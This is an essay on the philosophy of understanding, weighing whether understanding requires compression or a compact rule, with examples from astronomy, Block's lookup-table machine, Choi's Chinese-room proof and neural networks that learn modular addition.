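The history of astronomy shows how both terms can shrink together. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more precisely than anyone before him. Kepler found three laws in those records: the planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the sun take longer to go around it. With these laws, an astronomer can store an orbit as a few numbers, such as its size and how far it departs from a circle, and calculate the planet's positions from them. Newton then explained Kepler's laws with laws of motion and gravitation that also apply to comets, tides and falling bodies. Kepler's laws already compress the planetary positions well, so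 Newton's laws shorten the total description only if D includes these other phenomena.

Queloz and Beckmann place these cases on two axes, the simplicity of the model and its predictive power. Brahe had "nascent" understanding, which is low on both. Newton had "elegant" understanding, which is high on both. Deep learning systems and large climate models often have "opaque" understanding, because they predict well but are too complicated for people to follow. Historians tend to have "schematic" understanding, based on simple models that predict only a little.

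Queloz and Beckmann say people prefer elegant understanding partly for social reasons. Experts have to show others that they can be trusted, and teachers have to pass on what they know. Both are easier with a few brief principles. A network trained only to predict is under no such pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect its understanding to be opaque.

They also imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalog in shorthand. The book becomes much shorter, but the stenographer learns no astronomy. A zip program similarly shortens a text by finding repeated strings and common symbols. Queloz and Beckmann reply that both have found real patterns, but in the notation rather than in what it describes. Different compressors can shorten the same data by finding very different structures, so one has to ask which structure a compressor has found.

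Shorthand is a problem for the total-length reading on its own. When a stenographer copies a catalog of planetary positions into shorthand, the copy and the key needed to read it can together be shorter than the original, so the stenographer has compressed the data. Kepler's laws would save more, but a better shorthand still wouldn't give the stenographer knowledge of the planets. The shorthand would shorten next year's catalog as well, but it can't be used to predict where Venus will be.

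### Whether understanding needs a compact circuit

A year earlier, in 2025, the same two philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz, had proposed three tiers of understanding for language models. They call the lowest tier conceptual understanding. A model has it when one internal feature stands for the many ways the same thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

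The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes tracking a changing situation, as the Othello network does with its board. A model reaches the top tier, principled understanding, when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The main example is the rotation circuit for modular addition.

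Only the top tier matches the compact-rule reading. A model can store the facts of the middle tier as many separate links between features. Even a small, general circuit isn't always enough for the top tier. Many language models contain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". An induction head works for any pair of words, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

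"Compact" here must describe the circuit's steps, not the network's size, because a grokked addition network, even after compression, can take more bits to store than the whole addition table.

Both papers allow some understanding without a compact rule, but the 2025 paper requires a compact circuit for the highest tier, while the 2026 paper treats compactness as a matter of degree. Under the 2026 definition, understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, more accurate and more widely applicable. The model can be opaque, and whoever has it need not be able to put it into words. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a chess grandmaster's sense of a position.

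By the 2025 standard, a language model that adds by hundreds of partial rules lacks principled understanding of addition, however accurate it is. By the 2026 definition, it can understand addition if those rules preserve enough of the structure of arithmetic, though a model with one short rule would understand it more deeply. How much the two standards differ depends on how much structure is enough, which the 2026 definition doesn't specify. It also doesn't specify how to judge depth when the signs of it conflict, as in the orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues, where the network that fitted ellipses was more accurate but a law of force would apply more widely.

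Freeborn treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorizing it, and can use that model to derive approximately correct predictions. Stable "bridge principles" must also connect the model to the world, such as fixed rules for turning a scene into pixels and an output into a label. To rule out memorizing, Freeborn requires that the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded using it, L(M) + L(D|M), be less than L(D), the length of the data without a model.

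Compression isn't sufficient because a system can compress the wrong thing. An image classifier may do well on its training data by relying on backgrounds that happen to appear with certain animals. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, under which predictions should stay about the same when irrelevant details change, such as the background, the lighting or the way the data are encoded. The test also rules out the stenographer, because writing Brahe's catalog in a different notation could make the shorthand useless but wouldn't affect Kepler's laws.

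It is unclear which length Freeborn means by L(M). Freeborn calls the grokked addition network an especially clear case of understanding, but the network fails the condition if L(M) is the length of its compressed weights. If L(M) is instead the length of the function it computes, 72 bits, the network passes easily, but then the condition doesn't constrain the steps the network uses. A supplementary test works better, which requires that the description not grow in proportion to the number of training examples. The rotation circuit passes this test because it doesn't need a new part for each sum.

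Freeborn treats a single compact rule as part of the ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles explain many phenomena. Neural networks usually fall short of this ideal. According to the "fractured understanding hypothesis", they track real regularities, but mostly through a patchwork of partial, local solutions. Freeborn gives three reasons: flexible networks can fit data in many disconnected ways, gradient descent tends to find local solutions first, and there is little pressure to reorganize once the loss is low. The language models that add by heuristics are an example, and Freeborn credits them with partial understanding.

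A fractured model lacks unity, whereas an opaque one is too complicated for people to follow, and one network can be both. The grokked addition network was hard to interpret until Nanda and colleagues worked out its algorithm, but it wasn't fractured, because the same few components produced all its answers.

### The accounts compared

In the table, "ambiguous" marks a requirement that an account's wording leaves open.

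| Account | Low loss | Short total length | Compact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaitin | Only as part of the total | Required | Not required |
| Hutter's contest | Only as part of the total | Required | Not required |
| Sutskever | Required | Ambiguous: depends on what "compress" refers to | Ambiguous: expects the model to find rules, but not necessarily compact ones |
| Unificationists | Not the measure | Ambiguous: they count assumptions or patterns, not bits | Required, in scientists' explanations |
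| Wilkenfeld | Must generate useful, accurate information | Required, but ambiguous about whether the mental process counts | Not required |
| Zhang and Liu | Not enough | Required in principle, but their formula omits the weights and errors | Not required |
| Beckmann and Queloz, highest tier | Must be right on unseen cases | Ambiguous: "compact" isn't defined in bits | Required |
| Queloz and Beckmann | Required, as a matter of degree | A shorter model means deeper understanding | Not required, but people prefer it |
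| Freeborn | Required, and must be robust | Required, but ambiguous about which model length counts | Part of the scientific ideal, not required |

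## Does understanding require a compact rule?

Of these accounts, only unificationism and the highest tier in Beckmann and Queloz require a compact rule. The argument for requiring one starts from an imaginary machine that has no rules about its subject.

### A machine that stores every conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a computer that could pass. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers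 thought of every reply in advance.

Applied to understanding, the argument runs:

1. A large enough table of replies could answer as sensibly as a person who understands the conversation.
2. The table would understand nothing.
3. So sensible answers aren't enough for understanding, and it matters how a system produces them.
4. Therefore understanding requires a compact rule.

Block argued for the first three steps, but about intelligence rather than understanding. The usual objection is that no such table could exist. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test needs about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

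Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants the logical point and calculates how long a conversation a table could sustain in the real universe. He puts the universe's storage capacity at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The table doubles in size with each additional bit of conversation, so it would exceed that capacity after about 670 bits. At 5 bits per English word, that is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits of storage would be enough for only about 800 words. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for communication time, which cuts the limit to a few seconds, according to the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also stressed the difference between programs that grow exponentially with conversation length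 and programs that don't.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

But even if Block is right about the table, step 4 doesn't follow. He concluded only that at least one kind of processing is incompatible with intelligence. He said his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admitted he couldn't say much about what this richness is. Shieber's replacement condition is that a system's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A system with a hundred thousand narrow rules could easily meet that condition. The lookup-table argument therefore supports requiring some compression, which is already part of the total-length reading.

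Another of Block's examples suggests that compactness isn't his criterion for intelligence. He imagined a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the path of every elementary particle in their body. Given the starting positions, it applies the same few laws repeatedly and could run for a decade without extra equipment. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. If he is right, a machine can run on compact rules and still not understand what it types, because its rules describe particles and not the subject of the conversation.

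### Reaching cases that nobody stored

A table also has no entry for a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that several philosophers connect understanding with the ability to go beyond familiar cases. A mechanic who understands engines, for instance, can make sense of one they have never seen. This suggests a second argument:

1. Someone who understands a subject can handle cases they haven't met.
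2. Stored cases give no answer to a new case.
3. Only a compact rule can supply the missing answer.
4. So understanding requires a compact rule.

Choi (2026) proves something close to premise 2 in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. The proof concerns John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The questions can include sums of any numbers, so there are infinitely many. The book has finitely many pages, so it can't list all the answers and must contain a procedure for arithmetic. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the procedure is short, or that there is only one.

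Choi also proposes a stricter test. Let N be the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C the length of its description in bits. The ratio

log₂ N / C

falls towards zero as a lookup table grows. A system knows a domain, in Choi's sense, if C stays fixed while N grows without limit, so that the ratio does too. A program that adds numbers of any length passes. An electronic circuit for adding n-digit binary numbers does not, because doubling the digits roughly doubles the number of gates. Choi says that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition.

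This test is too strict to identify compact rules. An adding circuit can consist of one small unit repeated many times, and a description that gives the unit and the number of copies hardly gets longer as the circuit grows. The circuit fails only because Choi counts the gates. The network that adds by rotation, which is the best-studied example of a compact rule in a neural network, would also fail. It needs a stored angle for every number, so its description keeps growing with the number of possible answers, which is how Choi defines memorizing.

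Premise 3 is false, because a collection of many partial rules can also reach new cases. How far it reaches depends on the rules. The range neurons in language models don't extend to larger numbers, but the last-digit table works for sums of any size. A finite system that covers infinitely many cases must have some parts with unlimited range, but it can have any number of them. In the calendar, for example, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. These three divisibility tests settle every future year. A calendar with a hundred more exceptions could do the same, though few people would call it compact.

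A defender of the compact-rule requirement could make the weaker claim that short rules are more likely to hold in new cases. The generalization bounds described earlier give this some support, but they cover only data from the same distribution as the training data, and they apply equally to a set of heuristics and a single rule of the same length.

A short rule can also be wrong. If you mark points on the edge of a circle and join every pair with a straight line, two points divide the circle into 2 regions, three into 4, four into at most 8 and five into at most 16. The shortest rule that fits these numbers is that they double each time, but six points give at most 31 regions. Preferring the simplest rule that fits is a good strategy with limited data, as Grünwald argues, but that rule may still fail on the next case.

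### Trusting answers outside the tests

Beckmann and Queloz have a different reason for caring about unifying mechanisms:

1. A record of correct answers doesn't show whether a few unifying principles or a swarm of shortcuts produced them.
2. Unifying principles are reliable in unfamiliar cases, and shortcuts aren't.
3. So a good record doesn't justify trusting a language model as one would trust a person who understands the subject.

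The experiments on arithmetic support premise 1. A model may also contain a sound mechanism and fail to follow it. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms, in which a circuit that processes logical form competes with others that respond to content. Models are less likely to accept "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about apples and fruit. Both arguments are valid (given that there are apples), but the first has absurd premises. Researchers also found that the Othello network seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, and they suspected that shortcuts required less computation by then.

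Premise 2 is harder to defend, because people use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when a shortcut is failing, override it and look for a simpler explanation. If so, people are trustworthy partly because they can correct themselves. But a person can do that before they have a compact rule for the subject, and having a compact rule doesn't guarantee that a system can correct itself.

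Ordinary testing can also justify a good deal of trust without any knowledge of the mechanism. Shieber works out an example. Suppose a system can answer at most half of all possible questions, and a judge asks it k questions chosen at random. The chance that it gets more than three quarters of them right is below

e^(−k/16),

or about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The calculation is the same for a rule, a bag of heuristics or anything else.

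But it covers only questions from the same pool. If users start asking a different kind of question, the old results may be useless, and knowing the mechanism becomes much more useful. Someone who knows that a model adds by combining ranges with last digits can work out which sums are likely to go wrong. This knowledge helps even if the mechanism isn't compact, although a compact one is easier to check.

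The trust argument is also about evidence. It gives people a reason to want a compact rule in a system they depend on, but it doesn't show that understanding consists in having one. Queloz and Beckmann themselves point out that robust ability can have other sources. Achilles, for example, is reliable in battle mostly because of his strength and reflexes.

### Compressing the past and meeting something new

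François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, objects to equating intelligence with compression, because compressing past data isn't the same as handling novelty. One can lay out the objection like this:

1. A model compresses data that it already has.
2. Understanding matters most in situations that differ from those data.
3. The best compression of the old data can leave out what a new situation requires.
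4. So compressing data well isn't the same as understanding.

The skull with a jaw that never moves illustrates premise 3, because the shortest network that draws it would be useless to someone who wanted to open the jaw. Queloz and Beckmann partly answer this, since they treat past data only as a substitute for future data. They accept that the substitute can mislead, because a superficial correlation may shorten the description of old data without helping with new data.

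The objection is good against the predictive and total-length readings when the data set is fixed, but it gives the compact-rule reading less support than one might expect. The rotation circuit is compact, but its weights stopped changing when training ended, and it can only add modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding. Fluid understanding is the ability to discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. This requires a way of finding new rules, and a system doesn't necessarily have that just because it found a rule in the past.

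ARC tests the fluid kind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of pictures, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first picture in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new picture. For instance, the rule might be that blue pixels fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that these puzzles are intuitive for people but usually harder for language models. Models have since become much better at them.

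AI systems now also solve open research problems in mathematics. The performance is real, but the mechanism remains in dispute. A model could solve an ARC puzzle by finding one compact rule, or by combining many program templates learned in training, as Chollet described language models doing in 2024. The scores alone don't distinguish these possibilities.

### Subjects without a short rule

The case against the requirement begins with subjects that people seem to understand even though nobody has found a short rule for them:

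1. People understand languages, diseases and periods of history.
2. No short rule covers any of these subjects.
3. So understanding doesn't require a compact rule.

Premise 2 is very plausible if the rule has to cover the whole subject. But the compact-rule reading requires only a short procedure that covers a class of cases, and these subjects contain many such classes. For example, most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed". Someone who knows English well can apply that rule to a new verb, but also has to remember "went", "bought" and a couple of hundred other irregular forms.

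Medicine is similar. Queloz and Beckmann say that we judge doctors less by how many isolated facts they can recall than by their grasp of how causes, symptoms and treatments are connected. A doctor can apply one such connection to many patients but will still need to remember many exceptions. Queloz and Beckmann also suggest that historians rely on outlines of how political and economic pressures work and of what motivates people. Historians use these outlines to think about questions such as what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. The outlines predict little, but they are short and apply to many events.

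The argument therefore defeats the demand for one rule per subject. It doesn't defeat the demand that understanding include some compact rules.

Single events are a bigger problem for the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees that a tumble dryer isn't working because it is unplugged. This person seems to understand the failure, though there is only one case to explain. A defender can reply that being unplugged explains the failure only because the person relies on a general rule that electrical appliances need power. That reply is convincing for the dryer but less so for the outbreak of a particular war, where a historian may trace how each decision led to the next without any general rule that links them.

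The connections between facts may matter more for understanding than the length of the description. In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell recalls an example by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner. Two robots, Alpha and Beta, have the same information about a topic. Alpha stores it as a list of statements, while Beta also stores explicit connections between them, rather like hyperlinks. Gardiner argues that Beta is in the better position.

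If the links take extra bits, Beta has the longer description and the better understanding. A defender of the total-length reading would have to show that the links save bits elsewhere, for instance by letting Beta derive some statements from others. Morales Carbonell combines the two ideas by proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, which a mind can compress. A compact rule can connect many facts, but so can many separate links in a graph.

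### Skill that people can't put into words

Aristotle thought that a person with practical wisdom judges particular situations well without applying explicit rules. Philosophers have made similar claims about master craftsmen and experienced judges. Their examples suggest the following argument:

1. Such people understand what they are doing, even if they can't state the principles behind it.
2. Anyone who has a compact rule can state it.
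3. So these people understand without a compact rule.

Premise 2 is false. The rotation network's output doesn't include a description of its method, so Nanda and colleagues had to work it out from the weights. A judge could likewise follow a short rule without knowing it.

Queloz and Beckmann say that a wise person copes with new dilemmas without storing every detail of past ones, and they take this as evidence that the person has compressed experience into something reusable. This is a reasonable argument for compression, but it isn't evidence for a compact rule, because a large collection of partial rules could also carry over to new dilemmas. The example can't settle the question without an account of how a wise person's judgments arise.

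Some philosophers reject premise 1 instead. Linda Zagzebski accepts that a chicken sexer, who sorts chicks into males and females at a glance, can know a chick's sex without being able to give reasons. But she finds it much less plausible that someone could understand the American Civil War without being able to explain how its parts depend on each other. Stephen Grimm disagrees, because he thinks a person can understand something without being able to put it into words.

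Psychological research complicates the question, because people's explanations are often worse than they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil showing that many people who think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedaling moves a bicycle forward, are badly mistaken. Keil and Leonid Rozenblit called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

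The research shows that feeling you understand something is poor evidence that you have a correct explanation, compact or otherwise. It doesn't establish how much of an explanation a person can lack and still understand something. The results could be taken as evidence against requiring a compact rule, since a standard that so many people fail seems too high for everyday understanding. But calling these cases illusions implies that the people didn't understand the mechanism. They may still ride a bicycle well, because that skill doesn't require a theory of chains and gears.

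### One axiom for all of logic

Humphreys's example from logic is meant to show that a theory can be too compact to understand easily. Nicod's single axiom, written with the Sheffer stroke, is

(A↑(B↑C))↑((D↑(D↑D))↑((E↑B)↑((A↑E)↑(A↑E)))).

It has 23 symbols, not counting brackets. Together with rules of inference, it yields every truth of propositional logic. As an argument against the requirement, the example would go:

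1. Nicod's system is more compact than the usual axioms and connectives.
2. People reason better, and seem to understand logic better, with the usual ones.
3. So understanding doesn't require compactness.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the usual systems are compact too, covering infinitely many truths with a handful of axioms and a few connectives. The example shows that the most compact system needn't be the best one for understanding, but understanding could still require a compact rule of some kind.

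It also shows that a short rule can take a lot of work to use, though far less than the perfect chess program did. Defining "and", "or" and "if" in terms of the stroke avoids the long formulas, but it brings back the usual connectives. Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that people need models they can both store and manipulate in their heads.

### Teaching and displaying what one knows

Queloz and Beckmann's explanation of why people value simplicity could remove much of the motive for the requirement. They name four pressures on human understanding. People need to predict what will happen, which by itself could favor very complicated models. They also have to store their models and think with them, so the models can't be too complicated. But a model can be manageable without being a handful of principles, and for that Queloz and Beckmann point to the social needs described earlier, earning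 trust and passing on knowledge. The argument one can build on this is:

1. People need to display their understanding and to teach it.
2. Short principles are easier to display and teach than complicated models.
3. These needs explain why human understanding tends towards a few simple principles.
4. So a system without these needs could understand a subject without compact rules.

Premise 3 is a hypothesis about how a human practice developed, and Queloz and Beckmann support it with philosophical argument rather than experiments. It can't be the whole explanation of compact rules. The networks that learned modular addition didn't have to teach anyone, yet a penalty on large weights was enough to make them replace stored answers with a rotation. Queloz and Beckmann themselves mention a non-social reason for compact rules, since a simpler model is less likely to fit accidental patterns in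 the data. Teaching and display are a better explanation of why people want principles they can state than of why a learner would have compact rules at all.

Premise 2 also needs a qualification. Short principles are easy to pass on, but understanding may not go with them. Myles Burnyeat, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denied that a speaker can pass on understanding the way one passes on knowledge. A passenger who hears that the train leaves at 4:15 knows when it leaves, but students who hear a correct explanation of type 2 diabetes may still not grasp how the disease works. A student can also memorize Newton's second law in a few seconds without knowing how to use it.

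The last step of the argument is the most doubtful. Even if people came to value simple principles for social reasons, understanding might still require them for other reasons. Queloz and Beckmann don't think understanding requires them, since they allow for opaque understanding in a network that predicts well even when circumstances change. A defender of the requirement has to say what this network lacks, and it can't be accuracy or the ability to handle new cases, because the network in the example has both.
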